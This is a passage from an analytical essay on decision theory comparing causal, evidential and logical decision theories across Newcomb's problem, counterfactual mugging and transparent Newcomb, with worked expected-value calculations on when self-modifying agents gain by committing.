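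A CDT agent could therefore end up building something very close to LDT, but only because making the distinction would cost more than it was worth. If an extortionist had the agent's original code and could demand millions, the $5,000 test would be worth paying for. The costs are also guesses for now, since nobody has a complete specification of LDT.

### Is the cutoff a fault in CDT?

A causal decision theorist can accept all these results. In *The Newcomb Problem* (2004), Burgess divides the problem into two stages, separated by the moment when the predictor has gained the information she will use. On this view, people should commit to taking one box before that moment, while they can still influence whether she puts the million in the box, and should take both boxes after it. That moment is the causal cutoff even if she makes her prediction later, as the example of the old scan requires.

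Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. The philosopher James Joyce illustrates this reply with a story, quoted by Arbital, about two women, Rachel and Irene. Rachel takes the extra $1,000, while Irene refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the type who refuses. But when she wishes to be like Irene, she is wishing for Irene's options, which is consistent with thinking that people of either type should take the $1,000 once it is on offer.

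Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent. Defenders of EDT will answer that an act is rational if it predictably earns a large enough reward in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares add that for any decision rule, however bad, one can construct a problem that rewards it. For example, a predictor could reward exactly those agents who always choose the alphabetically first option. They agree that such a problem would be unfair, because it rewards a way of reaching decisions. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will decide, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons.

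According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Burgess and Joyce both accept that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time, wanting one's future self to do one thing but wanting something else when the moment comes. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of action endorses. They count it in CDT's favor that its flaws can be identified using the theory itself, but they don't think a theory can be right if it implies that agents should abandon it as soon as possible. Arbital compares the CDT agent to people who pay $1 to throw a switch and another $1 to throw it back. The comparison is a little unfair, because the predictor gathers her information between the CDT agent's two payments.

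The case against the causal cutoff can't rest on inconsistency over time alone. The successor in Arbital's formula is perfectly consistent, since it always keeps its 7 o'clock standard, yet it still takes both boxes from a predictor who scanned the agent at 6. Arbital also grants that coherence is not enough, because the alphabetical rule would endorse itself too ("alphabetical" comes before "causal"). It also argues against Rachel's claim that she can do nothing now to change her type. Her algorithm is still working out what type she is, and in Arbital's view it could have been a one-boxing algorithm in the same sense in which anyone could have acted differently. In an example Arbital borrows from the writer Gary Drescher, people who raise a hand today settle whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to their raising it. A causal theorist can reply that this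 is a fact about today described as a fact about the past, whereas the money is either in the box or not, whatever anyone does next.

Schwarz challenges the other half of the formula, which has the successor take one box whenever the prediction can still be influenced. He accepts that an agent who knows it will face Newcomb's problem should bind itself before the prediction, but he doubts that agents should do so as a general precaution. He gives a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon works out what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem and puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes in that problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge case. Agents disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, and those disposed to take both get $1,001,000. If the demon and Newcomb's predictor never err and an agent is equally likely to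 meet either, the one-boxing disposition is worth $500,500 on average and the two-boxing disposition $501,000.

Arbital's account of functional decision theory allows problems that depend on how an agent is disposed to behave in any situation, so the Revenge case is hard to dismiss as unfair. A commenter on Schwarz's post gives a more practical reply, that people face something like Newcomb's problem whenever others decide whether to trust them, and that demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This seems right, but it makes the best successor depend on facts about the world as well as on when it is installed.

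Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory, since she will get more of what she wants out of life. A causal theorist can largely agree, because parents bring up their children before most of the relevant predictions about them are made. The two sides disagree about Meacham's predictor. If the predictor had filled the boxes before the daughter was born, a parent who reasoned causally would hope that the daughter grew up to take both.

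## Why does an agent that already knows the coin landed tails refuse to commit to paying?

An agent can also be too late to commit because of something it has learned, even if nobody has made a prediction about it yet. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's 2009 LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that is never wrong about what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. After the toss, Omega explains all this to the agent and reports that the coin landed tails.

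Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. Nesov notes that an agent who knew about the game in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused to pay. In his story the agent first hears of the game when Omega announces the result, so it never has that chance.

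A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already reported a similar case in 2007, which he had heard from Josh von Korff, a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Each day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god, and the god gives the traveller a gold coin only if the traveller would have given a beggar a penny. Von Korff observed that if people had no other way to get food, they would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread.

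Nesov rules out that kind of lesson by stipulating that the agent will never meet Omega again. Everyday versions of the problem usually leave such motives in. In one commenter's example, a lottery company comes to your house with its last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so a neighbor buys one for you with $100 of his own. It loses, and he wants his money back. Most people would probably repay him, but other commenters point out that you want to stay on good terms with him and want him to do the same again. He might also have given you a winning ticket even if you wouldn't have paid for a losing one.

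Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in practically every branch of reality. This matters to readers who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a truly random coin lands heads in some branches and tails in others. Without the stipulation, an agent could know that its own coin had landed tails and still believe that another version of itself was about to collect $10,000.

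### The toss, the prediction and the news

Three events can precede the agent's decision, though not necessarily in this order: Omega tosses the coin, Omega makes its prediction, and the agent learns the result. Suppose a program can rewrite itself on Monday so that it will pay Omega on tails, and Omega makes its prediction by reading the program's code. The table shows the program's expected gain, as of Monday, from committing to pay.

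| Situation on Monday | CDT agent | Agent that counts logical dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Omega has not tossed the coin or read the code | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| The coin has landed, but the agent doesn't know how; Omega will read the code on Tuesday | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| The coin has landed, but the agent doesn't know how; Omega read the code on Sunday | −$50 | $4,950 |
| The agent knows that the coin landed tails | −$100 | −$100 |

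The agent in the last column updates on what it learns, as a CDT agent does. So it also has a use for commitment, because otherwise it would refuse to pay once it learned that the coin had landed tails.

When all three events lie ahead, ordinary expected utility reasoning is enough to justify committing. A comment on the post *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues on these grounds that an agent should accept an offer to modify itself today so that it pays tomorrow. Yudkowsky, commenting on Nesov's post, wrote that any agent that doesn't pay in situations like this will modify itself so that it does. For muggings still to come, he is right about CDT agents, provided they expect to meet Omega and not someone who rewards refusal. Another commenter invents No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse to pay Omega. If the agent will meet one or the other, and the chance of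 No-mega is n, committing to pay gains $4,950 × (1 − n) and loses $10,000 × n in expectation, so it is worthwhile only if n is below about 0.33.

Now suppose that Omega tossed the coin last year and has kept the result in a drawer. The CDT agent can do nothing about how the coin fell, but it couldn't have done anything about that before the toss either. By committing, it affects only whether Omega will pay if the coin landed heads, and it can still affect that as long as Omega has yet to read its code. A comment on Nesov's post says accordingly that the coin needs to be 50/50 only from the agent's point of view. (A reply adds that Omega must not have used its knowledge of the result in deciding whether to offer the bet. If Omega offered it only after tails, the offer itself would tell the agent how the coin fell.)

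If Omega read the code on Sunday, however, the CDT agent refuses to commit. If the agent assigns probability r to Omega having predicted payment, a program that will pay is worth 0.5 × r × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, and a program that will refuse is worth 0.5 × r × $10,000. Committing therefore costs $50 on average, and the calculation would be the same if Omega tossed the coin next week. An agent that takes logical dependence into account expects Sunday's prediction to match what it does on Monday, so it still expects to gain $4,950 by committing.

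Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, it refuses to commit under either theory, even if Omega hasn't read its code yet. Its choice may still affect Omega's prediction or be logically connected with it, but the prediction affects the agent's money only if the coin landed heads. In another variation from the comments, Omega says that it will toss the coin in a thousand years and already knows that it will land tails. An agent that believes this has as little reason to commit as one that has just seen the coin land tails.

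### Why the $4,950 doesn't persuade an informed agent

The post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* discusses the source of the two figures of 0.5 in Nesov's calculation, which are the probabilities of someone who hasn't heard the result. An agent that has heard it replaces the first with 0 and the second with 1, so the sum is −$100.

One of Nesov's commenters, who thinks the agent should pay, tries a rule based on what the agent would have committed to if it had considered the problem earlier with full knowledge of the facts, but finds a flaw in it. With perfect knowledge, the earlier agent would also have known that the coin was going to land tails, so it would have committed to refusing. The rule leads to paying only if the earlier agent knows about the game but not the result. Another commenter asks which body of information to judge from, and thinks the information he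 actually has is the most natural choice.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes problems in which deciding from an earlier standpoint benefits the agent that is deciding from problems like counterfactual mugging, in which the gain goes to other possible selves. An agent that knows the coin landed tails no longer believes those selves exist, so whether there is a gain depends on which prior one uses. Paying is therefore harder to defend than one-boxing. One-boxers can point to the million dollars they usually receive, while everyone who pays Omega after tails ends up $100 poorer than those who refuse.

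DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, defends this kind of refusal on general grounds, using an idea from the philosopher Brian Hedden. On this view, an agent before and after it receives some news counts, for purposes of rationality, as two decision-makers with the same values but different evidence. The earlier one may bind the later one if it can, and should do so when that is worthwhile. But if it merely intends the later one to pay, the later one has no obligation to comply, just as nobody has to follow a social norm merely because someone else endorses it. One can apply this to counterfactual mugging, where the agent before the toss cares what happens on both heads and tails, while the agent that has seen tails doesn't care what happens on heads.

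DiGiovanni's argument relies on the premise that an agent should judge by the evidence it has now, which people who want the agent to pay after tails reject. If the premise is right, an agent can agree that committing before the toss would have been wise and still be glad it didn't commit, because the commitment would have been a good bet on the evidence available then but would have left the agent $100 poorer now.

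The agent still refuses to commit to paying if it judges whole dispositions instead of single acts, because once it knows that a deterministic coin landed tails, it no longer considers the world in which the coin lands heads. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes this objection to the philosopher Will MacAskill's proposal to apply CDT to personalities and rules as well as to acts. Similarly, comparing rules didn't lead to one-boxing in transparent Newcomb when the agent held the full box fixed.

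Some agents are never ignorant of the outcome. Meacham imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's first beliefs already include what is in both boxes. Even an EDT agent that can bind itself will take both, because it never expects one-boxing to make it rich. Similarly, if a programmer who knows the coin landed tails writes that result into a program's initial beliefs, committing to pay will never look worthwhile to the program. This informational limit corresponds to the causal limit that arises when a predictor acts before the agent exists.

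### How sure must the agent be?

The agent need not go straight from ignorance to certainty. Let p be its probability that the coin landed heads, and suppose that Omega has yet to read its code. Committing to pay is worthwhile if

p × $10,000 > (1 − p) × $100

which holds whenever p is above 1/101, or just under 1%. So the agent should commit even if it is fairly sure that the coin landed tails. Suppose a witness saw the coin and reports tails. If the witness is right 95% of the time, p is 0.05 and the commitment is still worth $405. With a witness who is right 99% of the time it is worth exactly $1, and with one who is right 99.9% of the time it loses about $90.

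For an agent that has heard the witness report tails, an increase in her accuracy from 99% to 99.9% reduces the value of committing by $91. The loss is far larger when measured before the toss. If the agent can't commit until it has heard the report, a witness who is right 99% of the time leaves it willing to pay regardless of what she says, and this willingness is worth $4,950 in advance. With a 99.9% accurate witness, the agent will almost always refuse to pay on tails. Omega can foresee that, so the agent loses nearly all of the $4,950.

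The threshold for p depends on the stakes. It equals the payment divided by the sum of the payment and the prize. If Omega offered only $101 on heads, p would have to be above 100/201, which is barely below one half, so almost any hint of tails would make the agent refuse. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* swaps the amounts, so that Omega asks for $10,000 on tails and gives $100 on heads. Nobody should commit to that bet with a fair coin. Another replies that he would still want to be the type of person who pays if the chance of being asked were one in a billion. This is consistent with the formula, since the threshold for these stakes is about 0.99 and p would be well above it.

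An agent that doubts Omega's report might seem to have some probability of heads left to work with. But the doubt has to concern the coin alone. If the agent suspects Omega of lying about the toss, it also has less reason to believe in the $10,000. (An agent that thinks it may be a simulation, which Omega is running in order to make its prediction, hasn't fully ruled out heads either.)

### One condition for both cutoffs

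The agent may also be unsure whether Omega will read its new code or has already made a prediction from an old snapshot. Let q be its probability that, if the coin landed heads, the prediction responds to the modification. Otherwise the prediction comes from the snapshot, and Omega predicts payment with probability r whatever the agent installs. Then

value of committing to pay = p × [q × $10,000 + (1 − q) × r × $10,000] − (1 − p) × $100

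value of refusing = p × (1 − q) × r × $10,000

The terms with r cancel when one is subtracted from the other, so committing is worthwhile if

p × q × $10,000 > (1 − p) × $100

The informational cutoff enters through p, which falls toward 0 as the agent gathers evidence of tails. The causal cutoff enters through q, which falls toward 0 as the agent becomes surer that Omega made its prediction from an old snapshot. Since the two are multiplied, a low value of one can be made up by a high value of the other, within limits:

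| Probability of heads (p) | Committing is worthwhile if q is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1/101 or less | no value is high enough |

An agent that doesn't know how the coin landed should commit even if there is only a 1% chance that Omega will read its new code. An agent that is 99% sure of tails should commit only if it is almost certain that Omega will. Committing gains the agent nothing if either the probability of heads (p) or the probability that Omega will read the new code (q) is 0. The expected cost depends only on p, so the CDT agent expected to lose $50 by committing when Omega had already read its code, but $100 when it knew the coin had landed tails.

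If Omega sometimes makes mistakes, q becomes the amount by which installing a payer raises the probability that Omega predicts payment, as Δ did in Newcomb's problem. An agent that counts logical dependence can set q to 1 even when Omega used an old snapshot, as long as the prediction is perfect. Only p can then make it refuse. An updateless CDT agent keeps p at 0.5 whatever it learns, so only q can make it refuse. Even if it knows on Monday that the coin landed tails, it will commit if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that Omega's prediction still depends on what it installs.

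For people, q may rarely be the obstacle. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that hardly anyone needs to worry about predictions made before they bound themselves, because nobody has predicted them in enough detail to matter. That leaves p as the obstacle, since everyone has already learned many facts.

If an agent learns that the coin landed heads before it commits, p is 1 and the commitment appears to be free, since the agent will never have to pay. If Omega looks only at the agent's current code, the agent can install a payer and collect $10,000. But Nesov's Omega considers what the agent would have done on tails. This agent would have learned of tails and installed nothing, so Omega has no reason to reward a commitment the agent made only because it knew it was safe, and q is 0.

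### Could the agent make itself forget?

An agent that learns the coin landed tails can still rewrite its code so that it will pay. It can also still sign Nesov's contract, after which it would hand over $100 to avoid forfeiting $1,000. Either commitment would work, but the agent refuses because, by its present beliefs, each would leave it $100 worse off. If it had signed the contract before the toss, it would now pay up to $100 to be released, so an early commitment helps only if the agent can't cheaply undo it after hearing bad news.

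The program may still have good reason to rewrite itself that day because of other tosses. If it expects to meet Omega again, it can install a successor that pays in every future mugging but not in this one. Yudkowsky's remark that non-payers will modify themselves is true of those future muggings, but it isn't a reason for the program to commit to paying in this one.

An agent that knows the coin landed tails will also refuse to erase that knowledge. Suppose the program can erase its record of the result before Omega reads its code. Erasure would return p to 0.5, and the program would again expect to gain $4,950 by committing to pay. But it has to decide whether to erase the record while it still knows the result. It can foresee that erasure will lead it to install a payer, which will hand over $100. Erasure is therefore worth −$100 to it, the same as installing the payer directly, so it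 will decline even if erasure is free.

An agent that knows the coin landed tails would rather protect itself against forgetting this than commit to paying. Meacham describes someone who knows that a coin landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet on it. An EDT agent in her place may prefer a strategy of always betting on heads to leaving the decision to her later self, who will have worse information. Likewise, a program that knows the coin landed tails and expects someone to wipe its memory would pay up to $100 to bind itself to refuse. If the wipe came without warning, the program would then commit to paying, and it would be right to do so given its beliefs at that point.

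Erasing the record might not even restore the program's ignorance. If the program would erase its record only after tails, it could infer from the gap in its memory that the coin had landed tails. It would have to erase the record after heads as well, or remove every sign of the erasure.

An agent that wants to stay ignorant of the result has to arrange this before hearing it. If it expects Omega to announce the result before it can rewrite itself, it should be willing to pay up to $4,950 to delay the announcement until after the rewrite. It could also arrange in advance for its memory to be wiped, but an agent that can do that before the announcement can usually rewrite itself then to be one that pays.

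## What if the boxes are filled but the agent has not yet looked?

In counterfactual mugging, the agent learns how a coin landed, and the coin has no connection with Omega's prediction. In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses, so it learns the result of the prediction. The causal cutoff comes when the predictor finishes her prediction, and the informational cutoff comes when the agent looks. Between the two, CDT and EDT agents disagree about whether to commit.

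### Which prediction fills the box?

Gibbard and Harper described the transparent case in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher argued for leaving the $1,000 in this case, even though the agent can see the million.

In Gibbard and Harper's version, as Meacham reports it, the predictor fills the large box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box. But an agent that sees the contents may base its choice on whether she filled the box. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* distinguishes four policies. A one-boxer takes only the large box whatever it sees, and a two-boxer always takes both. A conformist takes one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty, while a rebel does the reverse. Either prediction would be right about a conformist and wrong about a rebel. Meacham therefore bars rebels from playing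 and assumes a stingy predictor, who leaves the large box empty for a conformist.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the difficulty by having her predict only what the agent would do on seeing the box full. The post *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* uses the same rule. With a predictor who never errs, the results are:

| Policy | She predicts the response to a full box | She predicts the actual choice |
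|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | $0 | may not play |

Which commitment is worth making depends on the predictor's rule. If she predicts the response to a full box, becoming a conformist is enough. It is slightly better than becoming a one-boxer if she sometimes errs, because a conformist still collects $1,000 when she wrongly leaves the box empty. If she predicts the actual choice and is stingy, the agent has to commit to taking one box even if that box is empty.

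### Three moments at which to commit

Suppose the predictor forecasts with 99% accuracy how a successor would respond to a full box. A conformist successor is worth $990,010 in advance, and a two-boxer is worth $11,000. The table shows what the agent expects to gain by installing the conformist instead of the two-boxer. In the second row, p is a CDT agent's probability that the box is full.

| When the agent modifies itself | CDT agent | EDT agent |
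|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $979,010 | $979,010 |
| After the prediction, before looking | −$1,000 × p | $979,010 |
| After seeing the box full | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

CDT and EDT agents both commit before the prediction is made. Once the predictor has finished, the CDT agent expects committing only to cost it money, though perhaps very little. A conformist gives up the $1,000 only if the box is full. If the agent believes that the predictor foresaw its refusal, the probability p that the box is full is 0.01, so committing costs $10. It would therefore commit if it thought there was even a 1 in 98,000 chance that the predictor had not yet examined it. An EDT agent would commit even if it were certain that the prediction had been made, because it treats its commitment as evidence about what the prediction was.

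After seeing the box full, neither agent commits. If the box is empty, becoming a conformist costs nothing, but it gains nothing either.

### Why looking ends the correlation

An EDT agent that has not looked assigns a probability of 0.99 to the box being full if it becomes a conformist and 0.01 if it stays a two-boxer. That difference is worth far more than $1,000. Once the agent has seen the million, the probability is 1 in both cases. Taking both boxes would then indicate only that the predictor had made one of her rare mistakes, in the agent's favor. In MacDermott and colleagues' graph, the agent's decision carries information about its decision rule, which carries information about the prediction and so about the payoff. Observing the prediction blocks that path and leaves only the direct effect of taking the extra $1,000.

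If the predictor is perfect, an EDT agent that sees a full box also has a technical problem, because taking both boxes then has probability 0, and a probability conditional on an act with probability 0 is undefined. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every act a nonzero probability.

The correlation weakens gradually if the agent's information is imperfect. Suppose a messenger looks into the box and reports that it is full, and the predictor has forecast how the agent would respond to that report. The messenger and the predictor are each right 99% of the time. If the agent takes one box, it almost certainly gets the million, so taking one is worth about $999,900. If it takes both, either the predictor or the messenger has made a mistake, and the two are equally likely, so taking both is worth $501,000. An EDT agent would take both only if the messenger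 erred less than about once in 100,000 reports, and seeing the money directly is normally more reliable than that.

### EDT agents that bind themselves in time

An EDT agent that can foresee this will bind itself before it looks, as Meacham's self-binding agent does. Binding itself can benefit the agent even if the predictor acted before the agent existed.

An EDT agent that can't bind itself will prefer not to look, as it does in Newcomb with Looking, where Everitt and colleagues let it look into the opaque box. By its own calculation, it should pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. They regard the winning behavior as being indifferent to looking and then taking one box. An EDT agent can do that only if it has already bound itself.

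By the same reasoning, an EDT agent should sign the $300,000 contract against taking both boxes if it knows that someone will open the large box before it chooses. It can sign even after the prediction has been made.

*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* describes a simpler commitment device. Before looking, the agent puts $1,001 in escrow and gets it back only if it takes one box. This is $1 more than the small box holds, so taking one box is better whatever the agent sees. If the large box is full, the agent gains $1,000,000 by taking one box and $999,999 by taking both. If the large box is empty, the agent breaks even by taking one box and loses $1 by taking both.

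Whether an EDT agent makes the deposit depends on how it thinks about its later choice. A myopic agent treats that choice as still open. Taking one box brings $1,000,000 with or without the deposit, so the agent is indifferent to making one, and the smallest fee would deter it. A sophisticated agent first works out that it will take one box if it has made the deposit and both if it hasn't. If the predictor is perfect, the agent then compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and makes the deposit. The post leaves open whether this counts as sophisticated choice in the textbook sense, because the likely contents of the box vary with the agent's earlier decision. This doesn't seem a serious worry for an EDT agent, which treats all its acts as evidence anyway. A CDT agent that knows the prediction has already been made will refuse, since the deposit would cost it exactly $1,000 whatever the box contains.

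Meacham discusses another case, from Frank Arntzenius, in which an EDT agent needs to bind itself before it hears a prediction. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether its bet will win. If she says it will win, an EDT agent would rather win $2 on the Red Sox than $1 on the Yankees. If she says it will lose, the agent would rather lose $1 on the Red Sox than $2 on the Yankees. So it always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the predictions, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7. An EDT agent that can bind itself before hearing the predictions will also bet on the Yankees.

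Meacham does not think such examples excuse EDT. He compares them with an older defence of CDT, which handles awkward cases by assuming that the agent can randomize. Critics reply that an agent with a randomizing device faces a different decision problem. Similarly, an agent that can bind itself before looking has options that are unavailable to someone who arrives to find both boxes open. A decision theory should cover that person's choice too.

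### A forecast that comes before the prediction

These events can also happen in the reverse order. Suppose an oracle tells the agent on Monday what the large box will contain on Wednesday, but the predictor won't examine the agent's code until Tuesday. On Monday night, the agent can still rewrite itself before the causal cutoff, even though it already seems to know the result.

If the oracle only knows the agent's habits, a CDT agent can commit as usual. The oracle expects an empty box because she expects the agent to remain a two-boxer, and the agent will probably prove her wrong by making itself a one-boxer. The case is harder when the future event itself causes the oracle's belief about it, for example if she is a time traveller who has seen inside the box. Gallow calls this foreknowledge in *Decision and foreknowledge*.

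Gallow argues that a CDT agent should not automatically hold such a fact fixed. The agent first updates on everything it knows, including the foreknowledge. Then, for each remaining possibility, it asks what each act would bring about, holding fixed only what is causally independent of the act. If it foreknows that a coin will land tails and can't influence the coin, it should refuse to bet on heads. But the contents of the box depend on what it installs, so they can vary with the act. Gallow also requires that if the agent performs an act in some possibility, the act's result is whatever actually happens in that possibility.

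This method is easy to apply to Newcomb's predictor, though Gallow doesn't do so. Let b be the agent's probability that it will install a one-boxer, and suppose the agent trusts the oracle completely. The predictor is 99% accurate.

| What the oracle says and what the agent does | Value of a one-boxer | Value of a two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| "Full", and it installs a one-boxer | $1,000,000 | $11,000 |
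| "Full", and it stays a two-boxer | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| "Empty", and it installs a one-boxer | $0 | $11,000 |
| "Empty", and it stays a two-boxer | $990,000 | $1,000 |

In the first row, the box will be full because the predictor will read a one-boxing program. If the agent had stayed a two-boxer, the predictor would probably have left the box empty, so the two-boxer is worth only $11,000. In the second row, the predictor is about to make a mistake in the agent's favor.

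If the oracle says "full" and we weight the first two rows by b and 1 − b, the one-boxer is better whenever b is above 0.011, so the agent should commit unless it is already almost certain that it won't. If the oracle says "empty", the one-boxer is better whenever b is below 0.989, so the agent has reason to commit until it is nearly sure that it will, and then has reason not to. Gallow considers this kind of instability a real problem for CDT, but an old one that also arises without foreknowledge.

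He also argues that deliberating can undermine what the agent thought it knew. As the agent finds itself installing a one-boxer, it should begin to suspect that the oracle was wrong to say "empty". Suppose the oracle errs once in 1,000 forecasts. An agent that is certain to install a one-boxer then gives the box about a 9% chance of being full. This puts the one-boxer about $79,000 ahead and removes the instability. An EDT agent with the same doubts would commit too.

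An EDT agent that trusts the oracle completely won't commit, because it treats the forecast like any other evidence. Once it has heard "full", it expects $1,000,000 from a one-boxing successor and $1,001,000 from a two-boxing one. So if the oracle says "full", a CDT agent will usually commit and an EDT agent won't. This reverses the result for agents choosing after the prediction but before looking, when only the EDT agent commits. The informational cutoff applied to CDT agents in the earlier cases because installing a successor didn't affect the fact that the agent had learned, but here it does.

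Some causal theorists disagree. Gallow discusses rules by Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern that differ from standard CDT only when the agent has foreknowledge. Under Hitchcock's rule, the agent first supposes that it performs the act, then takes the forecast into account. Under Stern's, it supposes the act while holding fixed the event that was forecast. Under either rule, an agent that has heard the forecast "full" compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and still takes both boxes, as it would if it had already looked.

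Gallow replies that knowing something will happen is different from knowing that it will happen *whatever one does*. In one example, a pauper is about to go into battle with a 90% chance of surviving in armor and a 10% chance without it. An oracle says that he will survive. If he buys the armor and lives, the armor probably saved him, so the forecast doesn't show that buying it was pointless. Gallow also argues that Stern's rule has an awkward result. Suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle says that the agent will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If the agent holds that fact fixed, taking the $1 looks just as good as taking the $100. Gallow's argument seems stronger, though anyone who thinks that foreknowledge is impossible, or that a choice that depends on b is unacceptable, may not want to rely much on this case.

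### Could the agent be the predictor's simulation?

Even after seeing the million, a CDT agent might suspect that it is a copy the predictor is running, as it might when she works from an old snapshot. Here she would show the copy a simulated full box and watch what it did. If the agent is the copy, the predictor has not yet decided whether to fill the real box and the agent has not yet seen it, so neither cutoff has been reached.

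Let s be the probability the agent assigns to being the copy, and suppose that the original would take one box if it found the million and both if it didn't. Taking one box then raises the original's payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy, and costs $1,000 if it isn't. As in the opaque case, a CDT agent should take one box whenever s is above about 0.001. If s is one half, the expected gain from taking one box is $499,000.

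The value of s depends partly on what the agent expects to do. Suppose the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, and the simulated box is always full. If the agent will take one box, both the copy and the original will see a full box, so one half is a natural value for s. If the agent will take both, only the copy will see a full box, because the original's will be empty. An agent that sees a million dollars and expects to take both boxes should therefore conclude that it is certainly the copy, and in that case it should take one. So a CDT agent that sees the million can't consistently settle on taking both. An agent that sees an empty box knows that it is the original, and it takes both.

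The calculation assumes that the copy cares about the original's money. Suppose instead that the copy values its own simulated winnings like real ones, and values each dollar the original receives at c dollars of its own. Taking one box then costs it $1,000 whether or not it is the copy, and with s at one half this is worthwhile only if

0.5 × c × $999,000 > $1,000

or c is above about 0.002. A copy that cares a fifth of a cent about each of the original's dollars will just about do. A wholly selfish copy has c = 0 and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the original's box empty. The assumption is natural for a program whose goal is to raise the balance of a particular bank account, since its copy will have the same goal. It is less natural for one whose goal is to get money for itself.

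*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* also argues that this kind of uncertainty would lead both CDT and EDT agents to take one box. It considers several ways the predictor might run her simulations. In one, she tests the agent with a full box and then with an empty one before the real choice, so two of the three occasions are simulated. The author is less sure that the agents would realize they must choose the same way whenever they see the same thing.

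### How far can the simulation argument go?

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate how generally the argument works. "Anthropics" here means reasoning about which observer one is. The *ex ante* optimal policy is the one that would have been best to commit to before the problem began. They judge "best" evidentially, counting everything that varies with the agent's policy, even a prediction based on the agent's genes.

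Their simplest extension deals with an imperfect predictor. Suppose the predictor fills an opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if it takes both. In advance, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. The agent then faces a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a well-known dispute about how to assign probabilities to possible worlds in which one wakes a different number of times. One school would put the probability that the agent is the simulated copy at 1/3, and the other at 1/4. Both are far above the probability a CDT agent needs to take one box.

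The agent's other connections to its surroundings can be more complicated. Cooper and colleagues let the agent randomize, and they describe each connection by a function that takes the agent's probabilities for its acts and gives the probabilities for whatever depends on the agent. A finite number of simulations can reproduce the function exactly if it is a polynomial with no negative coefficients, and simulations can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. Cooper and colleagues also offer a method without explicit simulations, in which the agent gives some probability to being each thing that depends on its policy, with more weight on things that respond more strongly to small changes in that policy.

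If the function is smooth, they prove, a CDT agent with such beliefs can always settle on the best policy to have committed to. "Settle" means that as long as the agent expects to follow the policy, it sees no causal advantage in departing from it. The proof rests on a match between two calculations, which transparent Newcomb illustrates. Let x be the probability that the agent takes one box on seeing the million, and suppose that it takes both if the box is empty. The predictor simulates the agent once and copies the result, so the box is full with probability x. The agent's expected payoff, judged in advance, is

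x × ($1,001,000 − $1,000x) + (1 − x) × $1,000

and its slope is $1,000,000 − $2,000x. Now take the agent that sees a full box. As the copy, it gains $1,000,000 − $1,000x for the original by taking one box. As the original, it loses $1,000, and it finds itself in that position x times for every time it is the copy. Adding the two with those weights again gives $1,000,000 − $2,000x. Whenever the slope is positive, the CDT agent has reason to take one box more often, and here the slope is positive for every x. Cooper and colleagues do not discuss transparent Newcomb by name, but they extend their theorem to agents with several possible observations by treating each observation separately.

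The theorem guarantees only that the best policy is among those the agent could settle on, so the agent may still choose a worse one. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice without remembering her first choice and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can model each of Theodora's choices as following the majority of three simulations of Dorothea with probability 5/6, and going against it otherwise. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. With these beliefs, CDT allows her to defect for certain, to cooperate with probability about 0.36, or to cooperate with probability about 0.88. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy in advance, but cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst policy of all.

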